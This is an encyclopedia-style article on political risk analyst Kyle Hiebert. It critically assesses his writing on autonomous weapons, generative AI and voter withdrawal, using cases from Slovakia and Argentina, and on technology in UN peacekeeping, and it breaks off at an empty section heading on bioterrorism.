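# Kyle Hiebert: Career and Writing on Conflict, Technology and Democracy

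## Career: the Africa Conflict Monitor, independent analysis and CIGI

Kyle Hiebert, who also signs his work Kyle Volpi Hiebert, is a political risk analyst in Montreal who writes about armed conflict, globalization and new technology. Readers interested in artificial intelligence (AI) and democracy may meet his name through *Generative AI Risks Further Atomizing Democratic Societies* (2024), an essay he wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Earlier he was deputy editor of the *Africa Conflict Monitor*, a monthly report on war and terrorism in Africa. (He is not the soccer player of the same name, a Canadian defender whom MLS NEXT Pro has profiled.)

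The 2024 essay appeared in a year when observers worldwide were bracing for the effect of generative AI on elections, according to *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Part of the worry concerned deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A deepfake can serve as disinformation, which is false or misleading information spread with intent to deceive. By this definition, a voter who forwards a fake clip believing it is real is passing on a falsehood but not spreading disinformation.

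Hiebert works in political risk analysis, the assessment of how political events, conflict and policy may harm states, organisations or businesses. A mining company might pay for this analysis when deciding whether to open a site near an insurgency, and so might an aid agency with staff in the same district. The analyst works out who holds power, what they want and what they can do, and then how this affects the client.

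### What the author notes establish

The public evidence for Hiebert's career consists mostly of author notes, the two or three sentences that an outlet prints beside a writer's articles. Authors usually supply these themselves, so they are decent evidence of which jobs he has held. None of the notes gives a year, however, so it is hard to tell from them when he held each job.

The earliest description of Hiebert accompanies an article on autonomous weapons that he wrote for CIGI, dated 27 January 2022 (Hiebert, 2022). CIGI called him a researcher and analyst who had formerly worked in Cape Town and Johannesburg as deputy editor of the *Africa Conflict Monitor*.

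Later notes repeat that line almost word for word and add to it. Computer Weekly, a British technology trade magazine, has an undated profile titled *Kyle Hiebert*, online in February 2026, that calls him an independent researcher and political risk analyst, a contributing writer for CIGI, and a consultant for the African Futures initiative at the Institute for Security Studies. The profile lists no articles. A note on OpenCanada, a Canadian online magazine on international affairs, was online in September 2026 and says he is based in Montreal and focuses on globalization, conflict and emerging technologies. CIGI used nearly the same description at the end of his article *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published between March and August 2026, but put a new title first, Digital Policy Hub visiting fellow.

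These notes differ in what they include, but they do not conflict. Only Computer Weekly mentions the African Futures consultancy. Its absence from the others is weak evidence that the work has ended, since notes this short leave most things out. "Contributing writer" may be an older description than "visiting fellow", or he may have been both at once.

### The Africa Conflict Monitor and African Futures

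The *Monitor* was a subscription product, more like a consultancy's briefing than a magazine. It began as the *Africa Conflict Monthly Monitor*, and by the spring of 2013 its publisher was selling it at introductory prices. The launch offer, Consultancy Africa Intelligence's *Africa Conflict Monthly Monitor* (2013), listed a one-month subscription for up to five users in one organisation at $95, with 35 per cent off for a full year and a premium version for unlimited distribution. The publisher aimed it at foreign governments, businesses and international non-governmental organisations with a stake in African security.

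The Africa Conflict Monitor offered country-by-country analysis, regional overviews, guest articles and interviews. Consultancy Africa Intelligence promised that each edition would identify social and political developments that might turn violent, assess what outside interventions were achieving, and forecast the course of particular conflicts. It would also follow the internal workings of armed groups such as Boko Haram in West Africa and al-Shabaab in the Horn of Africa. This is essentially political risk analysis, sold as early warning. The description comes from sales copy, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were any good.

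The founding editor was James Hall, an American who, according to The Cipher Brief, moved to Swaziland in the 1980s and later wrote six books on African subjects. The publisher advertises intelligence from within the continent "by African insiders" in the African Union library's catalogue entry, Consultancy Africa Intelligence's *Africa Conflict Monitor*. Hall fit that description through long residence rather than birth.

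The catalogue entry for the March 2017 continental survey, *A Review of Key Conflict-Related Developments Across the African Continent* (2017), lists the publisher under a different company name, In On Africa. The *Monitor* therefore ran for at least four years. Hiebert's time there must have fallen between the 2013 launch and January 2022, but the exact dates are unknown, as is what he wrote or edited for the *Monitor*.

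African Futures is the forecasting arm of the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation with its head office in Pretoria. Its researchers model how population, education, economic growth and government in African countries might change over decades, and how different policies would alter the result. The ISS staff page describes a similar book from March 2020, on growth and the "emerging futures" of African nations. Computer Weekly gives no dates or projects for Hiebert's consultancy, so his part in any of this work is unclear.

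### Contributor and visiting fellow at CIGI

CIGI, founded in 2001 and based in Waterloo, Ontario, describes itself as an independent, non-partisan think tank on international governance. People can be associated with it in several roles, and an author's role affects how much institutional weight an article carries. Staff, including research associates, help plan and produce the institute's research. Fellows are affiliated experts, often for a fixed period. Contributing writers supply articles.

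The menus on CIGI's *Publications* page list opinions separately from papers, policy briefs and special reports. Hiebert's two articles on autonomous weapons are commentary of a few thousand words at most. CIGI printed a disclaimer under both saying that the opinions are the author's and do not necessarily reflect those of CIGI or its board, so citing them as CIGI's position would be a mistake.

The visiting fellowship is a closer tie, but not a staff job. The Digital Policy Hub is a CIGI research programme on the governance of new technologies, covering subjects from AI and quantum computing to mRNA vaccines and electric vehicles. According to Altiorem's *Digital Policy Hub*, an entry in an online library on sustainable finance, CIGI launched it in 2023 and hosts fellows for up to 12 months. Most are students or postdoctoral researchers; the visiting fellows are outside professionals. Fellows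 produce working papers and present at research conferences. According to the University of Calgary's notice, *2024 Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) Digital Policy Hub Fellowship*, fellows stay at least four months and can combine residence in Waterloo with remote work, which would suit someone in Montreal. The Hub's 2025–26 call, as posted on NoticeBard, offered full funding to all fellows except visiting fellows.

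Hiebert's title in 2026 thus referred to a temporary research affiliation. The only editing post listed in the author notes is his role at the *Monitor*.

### Publications under both names

The bylines "Kyle Hiebert" and "Kyle Volpi Hiebert" belong to one person, since the notes under each describe the same deputy editorship in the same two cities. The longer form seems to be more recent, as CIGI used "Kyle Hiebert" in its newsletter on 30 June 2025 and "Kyle Volpi Hiebert" by the 2026 article on weapons. The Computer Weekly profile uses the shorter one.

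| Date | Outlet | Subject | Byline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 January 2022 | CIGI | Lethal autonomous weapons | Kyle Hiebert |
| By 4 March 2024 | CIGI | Generative AI and democratic societies | Kyle Hiebert |
| 30 June 2025 | CIGI | AI and bioterrorism | Kyle Hiebert |
| 2025 | OpenCanada | Technology and corporate interests in peacekeeping | Kyle Volpi Hiebert (author page) |
| March to August 2026 | CIGI | International limits on autonomous weapons | Kyle Volpi Hiebert |
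| 2026 | OpenCanada | The division of the internet into rival blocs | Kyle Volpi Hiebert (author page) |

The list shows the order in which he took up these subjects but not why he moved from one to the next. He kept writing about conflict after he turned to technology, and four of the six articles concern weapons, peacekeeping or terrorism.

### Autonomous weapons, 2022 and 2026

Autonomous weapons are the only subject on the list that Hiebert has returned to. Both articles approach the technology as a conflict analyst would, by focusing mainly on what governments want.

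In the first, Hiebert distinguishes lethal autonomous weapons, which identify, select and kill targets without human control, from guided bombs and ordinary military drones, which complete an attack on a target picked by a human operator. He reports that the world's first use of a lethal autonomous weapon may have come in Libya in March 2020, when Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones pursued forces loyal to the general Khalifa Haftar. His source is a report by a panel of experts to the UN Security Council, which described munitions "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Hiebert is right to hedge here ("may", "allegedly", "apparently"), because the passage he quotes describes how the weapons were set up and does not establish that any drone chose and struck a person on its own.

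Hiebert's case that a ban will fail rests mainly on the history of drones and the motives of the major powers, and does not depend on Libya. In the 2000s the United States was almost the only country with military drones. Less than two decades later, by some estimates, more than 100 countries had military drone programmes, and no international rules had developed to govern them. As for motives, Russia cannot compete economically with its rivals and looks for cheap advantages, while China has staked its ambitions on leading in new technology. The United States needs about 150,000 recruits a year, and Pentagon data from 2017 suggested that over 70 per cent of Americans aged 17 to 24 would not qualify to serve. Hiebert argues that, with incentives like these, the major powers will not agree to restrict themselves.

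He also presents both sides of the moral argument fairly. Supporters such as Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, think autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians by making fewer targeting mistakes, and machines do not loot or take revenge. Opponents want a human to be accountable for each decision to kill. They also fear that leaders will go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers die, a political problem that better targeting would not fix.

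Hiebert proposes a non-binding code of conduct. States would keep autonomous weapons out of any system that can launch a pre-emptive or retaliatory strike by itself, especially a nuclear one, and out of the hands of insurgents and terrorists. Existing law would apply to whoever ordered a weapon's use. The obvious objection is that if the great powers would ignore a treaty that took away an advantage, they would probably ignore a code too. The best reply available to him is that the code mostly requires what they already want, since no government gains from an accidental nuclear launch or from terrorists with better drones. Hiebert does not state this reply himself, and he calls his proposals "imperfect solutions".

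By 2026, countries were walking away from voluntary commitments about as easily as Hiebert had expected them to walk away from treaties four years earlier. He traces this through three intergovernmental summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. China endorsed the declaration at the first, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the one at Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined.

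He also considers whether companies might enforce limits on AI use that governments will not. The AI developer Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors, and struck a deal with its competitor OpenAI the same day. Hiebert sees this as an alarming precedent, and quotes a researcher who foresees a "race to the bottom". He also reports a counterargument from OpenAI's national security chief, who said that the company's contract allowed only cloud access, so nobody could build its models directly into weapons. Hiebert replies that defence start-ups were already working to do that. His point seems the stronger one, because one supplier's restraint matters little when a buyer can find another supplier.

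The 2026 article still calls for a code of conduct but now gives responsibility for it to middle powers. Hiebert argues that they should write the rules now and preserve them until the military powers see their value. He does not explain what would change the military powers' minds, and the proposal is the least developed part of the article.

Hiebert also expected little from the UN. He wrote that its talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons might be "nearing their twilight". In 2022 he had already described eight years of failure in the same forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. When 128 member states began a new round of talks in early March 2026, they still had not agreed on a ban or regulations. The forum's three-year mandate to examine the weapons was due to end that September, and a review conference in November was to decide what to do with the draft text.

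## The 2024 essay on generative AI and voters

In *Generative AI Risks Further Atomizing Democratic Societies*, Hiebert turned from governments' use of AI to its possible effects on voters. Hiebert worried more that people would stop believing anything and then stop voting than that they would believe deepfakes and vote accordingly, which is the more familiar concern.

### The argument

PYMNTS, a business news site, ran an abridged version of the essay on 4 March 2024. In that version Hiebert reasons roughly as follows:

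1. As generative AI spreads and improves, synthetic content multiplies, including political fakes.
2. Voters find it harder to tell what is true.
3. Some of them tire of trying. They drop out of politics and retreat into the endless entertainment that AI programs can supply.
4. Anti-democratic forces exploit their absence.

For the last step, Hiebert points to Steve Bannon, the former head of Breitbart News and an important figure in Donald Trump's rise. In 2018 Bannon described a strategy for influencing elections by manipulating the information environment, and Hiebert thinks authoritarian populists around the world now follow it.

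Hiebert's prediction that people will retreat from politics distinguishes his essay and explains its title, since people in an atomized society live as isolated individuals with little common life. Other writers expected the same flood of content to have different effects. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, thought that mounting mistrust would polarize people, and polarized voters have more reason to vote. Robert Gehl, in York University's *Political deepfakes will spread confusion and misinformation* (2023), argued that confusion helps people already in power, because citizens spend their energy working out what is fake and have none left for holding leaders to account. If Gehl is right, democracy can suffer even when turnout holds up, so Hiebert's conclusion could be true even if people don't withdraw from politics as he predicts.

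### The fake audio in Slovakia

Hiebert's first example is a fake audio clip that appeared two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly said it was fake. The clip was harder to rebut because it spread during the country's pre-election "silence period", when the law bars the media from discussing the election. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, whose party Smer opposed military aid to Ukraine.

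The PYMNTS version wrongly describes Šimečka as a contender for the presidency. The election was parliamentary, which means Slovaks vote for party lists and the parties then bargain over who governs.

Some newspapers asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung. Much of the speculation came from exit polls that had Šimečka ahead. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) suggest instead that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. Exit polls also question people who have just voted, so they should have picked up any shift against Šimečka that the clip caused. A gap between an exit poll and the count therefore mostly reflects error in the poll.

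The margin was also large for a two-day-old clip to explain. Smer won 22.9 per cent of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18 per cent, a difference of about 148,000 votes out of nearly 3 million. To change which party came first, the clip would have had to move about 74,000 voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or keep about 148,000 Progressive Slovakia supporters at home. A smaller effect might have shifted a seat or two. But first place did not settle who governed. Hlas, which came third with 27 seats, formed a majority of 79 of the 150 seats with Smer and a nationalist party, but it could have formed one of 82 with Progressive Slovakia and two other parties.

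Many ordinary factors favoured Fico. Gyárfášová (2024), in *Parliamentary election in Slovakia, 30 September 2023*, describes three and a half years of instability, with a pandemic, high inflation and constant fighting inside the governing coalition. Voters punished all four parties that had been in it. De Nadal and Jančárik also cite years of pro-Kremlin propaganda and an old cultural affinity with Russia. *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* (2023), from the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports elections abroad, called Smer's victory "not entirely unexpected".

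None of this shows that the clip had no effect, as De Nadal and Jančárik acknowledge. Researchers cannot easily see into encrypted messaging apps, so the studies sceptics often cite, in which few people encounter misinformation, may miss some of the exposure. The clip appears to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels. The researcher Samantha Bradshaw told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that an influence operation needs more than a deepfake. It also needs fake accounts that get past a platform's defences before anything goes viral. Prominent politicians shared the Slovak clip, and a politician with a large following can spread a deepfake without such accounts.

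### AI images in Argentina

Hiebert's other example, Argentina's 2023 presidential race, involved much more AI but much less deception. *Is Argentina the first AI election*, a New York Times story syndicated in Deccan Herald, reports that Economy Minister Sergio Massa's campaign fed photographs of politicians into Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, so that it could put more than a dozen of them into almost any scene. The campaign's images showed Massa as a soldier, a Ghostbuster and Indiana Jones, and the libertarian Javier Milei as a zombie and a villain in a straitjacket. Milei shared what appeared to be AI images of himself as a cartoon lion and of Massa as a Chinese communist leader, which drew more than 30 million views.

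Hardly anyone could have mistaken most of this for reality. The closest thing to a deceptive deepfake was a video from Massa's campaign in which Milei seemed to explain how a market in human organs would work. Milei had said that such a market was compatible with libertarian philosophy, but he had not given this speech. The campaign said it had labelled the video as AI-generated and meant it as a joke. When reporters showed it to Massa, he said he disagreed with that use of AI.

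Milei then won the runoff with 56 per cent of the vote, despite being the target of the campaign's most notorious fake. Olivia Sohr, of the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado, told Context for *How AI shaped Milei's path to Argentina presidency* (2023) that most of the false information consisted of invented newspaper headlines and made-up quotations rather than AI-generated content. She said these were cheap to make and just as effective.

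The better evidence for Hiebert comes from real footage. When a video showed Massa looking exhausted after an event, critics said he was on drugs and his supporters said it was a deepfake, but his own campaign confirmed it was real. Earlier in the race, the candidate Patricia Bullrich dismissed leaked recordings in which an adviser appeared to offer a woman a job in exchange for sex, saying, "They can fake voices, alter videos." It is still unclear whether the recordings were real. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the way anyone can disown an inconvenient recording once people know that convincing fakes exist. Hiebert had this kind of confusion in mind, which can arise even when nobody has made a fake.

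The Argentine case fits less well with the idea that AI entertainment draws people away from politics. Massa's campaign said it used AI images because pop culture and memes might interest young voters in Peronism, a political movement then 78 years old, so the entertainment was itself campaign material. It may not have brought anyone to the polls, but it is at least as reasonable to expect politics to borrow from AI entertainment as to lose people's attention to it.

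### The 90 per cent forecast

Hiebert cites Nina Schick, who wrote *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, to show how much synthetic content might be coming. Schick predicted that competition among technology companies could leave as much as 90 per cent of online content artificially generated by 2025. The words "could" and "as much as" make the forecast hard to refute strictly, but we can still compare it with what happened.

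For text, the answer is not very close. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, across 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Pages from before 2022 helped with the correction because almost nobody was publishing AI text then, so nearly every flag was a false alarm. After correction, they estimated that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 were written or edited by AI.

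The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working backwards from these rates gives a share of about 11 per cent in January 2025 and 18 per cent at the end of that year. The latter is a fifth of Schick's upper figure. At the recent pace, the share would reach 90 per cent around 2034, or sooner if growth keeps accelerating.

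This counts every page in the archive, including old ones, but Schick's forecast may have been about new material, where the AI share is probably higher. Visokay and colleagues also describe a series by the marketing firm Graphite on newly published English-language articles, in which the AI share rose sharply at first and then stayed roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. They report another study, published in summer 2025, of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers. About 9 per cent of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets. None of these measurements covers images, video or social media posts. I think the forecast is far too high for web text and untested for the rest.

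It is less clear how much this matters for Hiebert's argument. AI text is most common on the web's least connected sites, where it reached 27.5 per cent of pages, against 11.6 per cent on the most central ones. The two least connected groups of sites account for about four-fifths of the total increase, and they include businesses such as a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor. A roofer's chatbot-written home page does not confuse voters, but a single audio clip on Telegram might confuse many. So even if Schick had been right about the total, Hiebert would still have needed to show that political fakes reach voters and change what they do.

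### Have voters withdrawn?

Hiebert's forecast that growing numbers of voters may give up on politics is more important to the essay than Schick's forecast. If Hiebert is right, turnout should eventually fall, particularly where voters have already seen prominent fakes, so Slovakia and Argentina are natural places to look for a decline.

| Election | Turnout | Previous comparable election |
| --- | --- | --- |
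| Slovakia, parliament, September 2023 | 68.5% | 65.8% (2020) |
| Slovakia, European Parliament, June 2024 | 34.4% | 22.7% (2019) |
| Argentina, president, first round, October 2023 | 77.1% | 80.4% (2019) |

Slovak turnout rose both times, and the larger rise came eight months after the fake audio, when voters had had time to hear about it. Over two-thirds of the electorate voted in 2023, even though more than half of the population, according to CEDMO's *Forward to the Past* (2024), expected some form of election fraud and little change whoever won.

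Argentina's three-point fall fits Hiebert's forecast better but is weak support for it. Voting is compulsory for most Argentine adults, so turnout there is a poor measure of enthusiasm, and the country was in an economic crisis.

Three elections cannot settle the question, since turnout depends on many things besides trust in information, but they do suggest that Hiebert's account leaves out anger. Gyárfášová says the Slovak campaign appealed mainly to fear and anger, and Milei won by tapping anger at the political mainstream. People who think the system is rotten may stay home, or they may vote to punish whoever runs it. In the University of Virginia's *Is That Real?*, an expert suggests that some AI messages might suppress turnout while others stoke anger and even violence.

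A deepfake can also keep people home more directly. In January 2024, a robocall used a fake voice of President Joe Biden to tell voters not to go to the polls. It was one of the cases behind the warning in The African Mirror that such fakes could depress turnout. But such a call works only on people who believe it, so it should be less effective on the people in Hiebert's prediction, who have stopped believing what they hear.

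Assessments written after the 2024 elections are mostly reassuring about AI's effect on the results. Tenove, McKay and Tworek, in *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections*, conclude that AI content has not yet decisively changed an election outcome, though they expect it to become a major challenge. According to *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, fears about AI in elections are overblown because mass persuasion is difficult, target audiences are hard to reach, and people's circumstances and culture influence their votes more than AI content does.

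These are good reasons to doubt that a deepfake will flip an election, but they are less relevant to whether voters withdraw from politics. Someone who ignores all political messages is very hard to persuade, and is also the sort of voter Hiebert worries about. A proper test would follow the same people through several elections, record how often they doubt genuine footage, and see whether the doubters become less likely to vote than similar people who started out equally interested in politics.

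Hiebert could fairly say that 2023 and 2024 were too early, since fatigue builds slowly. Other writers have also turned to slower harms. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Dean Jackson and Samuel Woolley argue that attention should shift to longer-term risks, including further damage to already weak sources of trustworthy information. CIGI's policy brief *Generative AI, Democracy and Human Rights* (2025) predicts more sophisticated disinformation campaigns and a further loss of trust in institutions. But a forecast of slow decline can't be checked without a date or a threshold, and Hiebert gives neither for voter apathy.

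### Can the warning do harm?

De Nadal and Jančárik argue that alarm about misinformation also does harm, because it encourages governments to pass laws they can use to police political debate. They cite findings that recent laws against misinformation, including those in Germany and Hungary, have weakened protections for independent journalism, and that several governments now punish "fake news" with fines or prison.

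Alarm might also damage trust directly. Each warning that people can no longer believe audio or video slightly increases the liar's dividend. Bullrich's defence would have sounded absurd to voters who had never heard of voice cloning. On this view, an essay warning of a flood of fakes adds to the distrust it describes.

Hiebert has a decent reply. The objection shares his premise that doubt spreads from fake recordings to real ones, and the disagreement is only over how much of the doubt comes from the fakes and how much from talking about them. Keeping quiet would not have helped much in Argentina, where Massa's campaign was posting AI videos on a public Instagram account. Labels are an imperfect substitute for general wariness, because people may fail to recognise deepfakes even with content warnings, according to *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes* from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation.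 De Nadal and Jančárik themselves say that playing down misinformation is as dangerous as exaggerating it.

The Slovak case doesn't fit either side's argument well. Surveys before the election found trust in the government at only 14 to 18 per cent. Bad government and years of propaganda had caused most of this distrust before anyone heard the deepfake clip, so neither deepfakes nor warnings about them can have been the main cause.

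The objection seems right about the 90 per cent figure. A reader who took it literally would have doubted nine in ten things online in 2025, when AI had written or edited fewer than one in five web pages. Hiebert didn't need the number, because voters can lose confidence in what they see even when fakes are rare, if they can't tell which ones are fake.

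## Two 2025 articles on technology and security

In 2025 Hiebert published an article on the technology that United Nations (UN) peacekeepers buy and another on the help that chatbots might give terrorists. He wrote the peacekeeping article with Carla Martínez, an independent investigative researcher, and OpenCanada published it on 17 October. It is the more original of the two, and most of its cases come from Africa, which he covered at the *Africa Conflict Monitor*.

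### The argument about peacekeeping

In *Techno Solutionism and the Business of Conflict in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations*, Martínez and Hiebert (2025) argue that UN missions are sliding into techno-solutionism, the habit of treating political or social problems as if technology alone could solve them.

They write that the trouble starts with procurement, because the UN's Department of Peace Operations tends to plan purchases of technology before working out what a mission needs it for. These purchases include surveillance drones and software meant to predict violence. Elsewhere in the UN system, people in need may have to submit to biometric scans, such as fingerprinting, before they can collect cash aid. Private companies supply or run much of this equipment, which gives them influence over missions and access to data about people who never agreed to share it. Officials, they argue,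 come to see a conflict through their data systems and treat a political dispute as a shortage of information.

That last step is the hardest to picture, but one of the authors' examples helps. Many missions log violent incidents in a database called SAGE. When the mission in Western Sahara simplified its version, according to Martínez and Hiebert, a large number of community militias ended up in a single category. Suppose two unrelated militias each burn a village. The database now holds two attacks by the same type of perpetrator, and an analyst looking for patterns may read them as one campaign. A mediator who relied on that analysis could end up talking to the wrong commander. (Western Sahara is an odd setting for this, since the conflict there is mainly between Morocco and one independence movement, the Polisario Front.)

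The evidence on private influence is weaker. Microsoft manages cloud systems for various UN agencies, opened an office in the UN's New York headquarters in 2020, and is developing a dashboard to warn the UN human rights office of abuses. In Mali, an intelligence unit identified targets with IBM software that needed a separate licence for every device. These examples show that the UN depends on its suppliers, but the article gives no case of a mission changing its plans to suit one, which it would need to establish influence.

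### Drones in the Central African Republic and Mali

Martínez and Hiebert use MINUSCA, the UN mission in the Central African Republic, as their main example of wasted money. The government in Bangui bars drones from some airspace, so the mission has spent less on them than it budgeted. Martínez and Hiebert write that the leftover money "sits idle" when it could be helping to protect civilians or disarm fighters.

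The mission's accounts suggest that it had little idle money. In the year to June 2023, it spent all but $485,800 of its $1.07 billion budget, according to the United Nations' *Rapport du Comité consultatif pour les questions administratives et budgétaires*, from the committee that reviews UN budgets. The year before, it left $316,600 of $1.04 billion unspent, according to the same committee in the United Nations' *Budget performance for the period from 1 July 2021* (2023). Both sums are below 0.05 per cent of that year's budget. In February 2024, the mission expected to spend its whole 2023/24 budget.

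These totals cover the whole mission, so it could still have greatly underspent on drones. But in those years it must have spent nearly all of any money left over from drones on something else. If civilians lost out, delay was probably the cause, because managers may hold drone funds for months before giving up and moving them.

Mali supports the article's argument better. The United Nations budget committee noted that in 2022/23 the mission there, MINUSMA, flew drones in the north for fewer hours than planned because the Malian authorities restricted flights. Operational costs came in $41.8 million under budget, partly for this reason and partly because several planes and five armed helicopters never deployed. So a host government can restrict drone flights after a mission has budgeted for them.

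Watching northern Mali from the air is a clear purpose for a peacekeeping mission's drones. The mission lacked the government's consent, which a junta can withdraw after the mission has signed its contracts. Neither country's drones are good evidence for the claim that missions buy first and find a use later.

Martínez and Hiebert also criticize the mission in Mali, which they say relied on a "rotating door" of drone companies: Saab, Airbus, the British subsidiary of Thales, and Israel Aerospace Industries. Changing suppliers keeps any single company from becoming indispensable, but each departing contractor might keep footage unless its contract forbids this.

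The severity of the risk depended on how the mission obtained each aircraft. The authors explain that the UN borrows equipment from member states, hires services from vendors, and owns some equipment itself. A list of manufacturers doesn't show which of these applies to each aircraft. If a national contingent brings its own drones, its government chose the supplier, and tighter standards for UN contracts might not apply.

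### The jammed drone in Congo

In October 2024 a UN surveillance drone crashed in North Kivu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, after someone jammed its GPS signal. The area was a stronghold of M23, a rebel group that Rwanda backs. Martínez and Hiebert cite the crash as evidence that militant groups are closing the technological gap.

UN investigators confirm the crash but differ on who had the technology. De Groof, Ndour and colleagues (2024), in *Midterm report of the Group of Experts*, write that the mission lost contact with the drone on 29 October during a reconnaissance flight over a combat zone. The drone drifted off course and came down near Lake Edward. A few hours earlier, M23's spokesman had publicly called on the mission to stop using drones.

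The investigators had already been tracking interference in the region since May. Some of it was jamming, which drowns out GPS signals so receivers stop working, and some was spoofing, which makes receivers calculate a false position or time. Pilots of non-military aircraft had to take manual control several times. De Groof and colleagues located three systems that caused the interference, two of them in Rwanda. According to Binnie, in *Rwanda using electronic warfare systems in DRC*, one stood on a hill less than three kilometres from the border and the other beside Kamembe airport, which the Rwandan army uses as a base for armed drones. The third was in Kanyabayonga, a Congolese town that M23 and Rwandan troops had recently captured, about 50 kilometres from where the UN drone had trouble.

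Sources close to both forces told the investigators that the Rwandan army and M23 were behind the interference. The investigators also concluded that Rwandan soldiers operated most of the advanced equipment on M23's side. Martínez and Hiebert do call M23 "Rwanda-backed", but Rwanda's support largely explains the interference, so the case more likely shows that a state can lend its allies an electronic warfare capability they would struggle to build. The Allied Democratic Forces, insurgents with ties to the Islamic State, are a better example of a militant group catching up by itself. According to the same UN report, they have tested explosives attached to commercial drones.

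The Congolese case does support the authors' larger point about political conflicts. The investigators published coordinates for all three systems, so the UN did not lack information. Yet in March 2026 the mission's deputy head, Vivian van de Perre, was still telling the Security Council about systematic GPS jamming in urban areas, as Africanews (2026) reported. Peace talks had stalled in 2024 because Rwanda would withdraw its troops only after Congo's army acted against the FDLR, an armed group hostile to the Rwandan government, while Congolese officials feared that the troops would stay for good if the operation failed. Better surveillance might help to verify a deal, but the two sides would still have to trust each other enough to make one.

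### Microsoft and the prosecutor's email

Martínez and Hiebert also warn that the White House could pressure American technology companies into withholding services from international bodies. They cite Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him.

Who cut Khan off is in dispute. In the Associated Press report *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, Quell (2025) cited court staff who said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, forcing him to move to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said in a statement that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft thus accepted that Khan lost access but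 did not say who made the decision.

Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, went further in February 2026. He told British MPs that the decision had been the court's and "not Microsoft's", according to the transcript in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report by The Register. His testimony is therefore a poor basis for deciding the matter.

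The article's wording still holds, because it says only that Khan "had his Microsoft email account disconnected". Its concern is with whole institutions, though, and if Microsoft's statement is accurate, the court kept its service throughout. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, told Milward that the main point was that Khan had been doing his job and was cut off. A UN mission could be in the same position if Washington sanctioned one of its officials.

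### Remedies, and the case for more technology

Martínez and Hiebert call for the UN to fundamentally rethink how it governs peacekeeping. They want it to go beyond technical safeguards and reconsider data stewardship (who looks after the information a mission collects and what they may do with it). They also want mandates to put the agency of local actors first, and they call for scrutiny of drafting defence and technology budgets in advance, which they suspect lets outside interests into missions.

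The demand about data is the easiest to act on because it addresses a specific gap. The authors say the UN has no standard way to assess what happens when it shares data with companies and outside security forces. The UN could start by requiring each mission to record, before signing a contract, who will see the data and when they must delete it.

Local agency is a harder issue because the governments in Bangui and Bamako are local actors too, and they used their agency to restrict UN drones. The authors treat the restrictions in Bangui as a handicap for the mission. They presumably mean the agency of communities rather than governments, but they don't explain what a mission should do when a village wants drones to warn of attacks and its government opposes them.

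Some budget drafting has to happen in advance. In April 2023, when the UN's budget committee was reviewing MINUSCA's spending plans for July 2023 to June 2024, nobody could be sure which flights the government would allow. A workable version of the proposal might release drone money only after the host had agreed to the flights.

Other researchers think missions have too little technology. Walter Dorn, a Canadian scholar who has long written about peacekeeping technology, argues that it helps missions protect civilians by letting peacekeepers see attacks coming. In the Central African Republic itself, for example, UN police used a $2,000 quadcopter to survey the area when armed groups moved towards a camp for displaced people, according to ADF's *U.N. Police and Soldiers Can Enhance Peacekeeping With Off-the-Shelf Tools* (2017), an article in a magazine on African security. Thirty-seven civilians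 died in the clashes, so the drone did not keep everyone safe. But it was cheap, had a clear purpose and didn't require a big defence contractor.

Recent budget cuts give a rough idea of what happens when peacekeepers can see less. In April 2026, the UN's peacekeeping chief, Jean-Pierre Lacroix, said that closing bases and reducing air support had weakened early warning, "creating blind spots" and limiting timely deployment (UN News, 2026). Lacroix was asking governments for money at the time, and the base closures may have mattered more than the reduced air support.

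Dorn's argument is partly compatible with Martínez and Hiebert's, since his is about what the tools can do and theirs is about how the UN buys and controls them. They are more likely to disagree about what comes next. Martínez and Hiebert trace an escalation from the first UN drone tests, in Congo in 2006, to February 2025, when Colonel Ismael Andrés, a Uruguayan peacekeeping official, proposed that the Security Council authorise drones with "defensive capabilities". That phrase could cover anything from protection against jamming to weapons. After the crash in North Kivu, the UN would have to consider what an armed drone might do if it lost its signal over a town.

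### AI and bioterrorism

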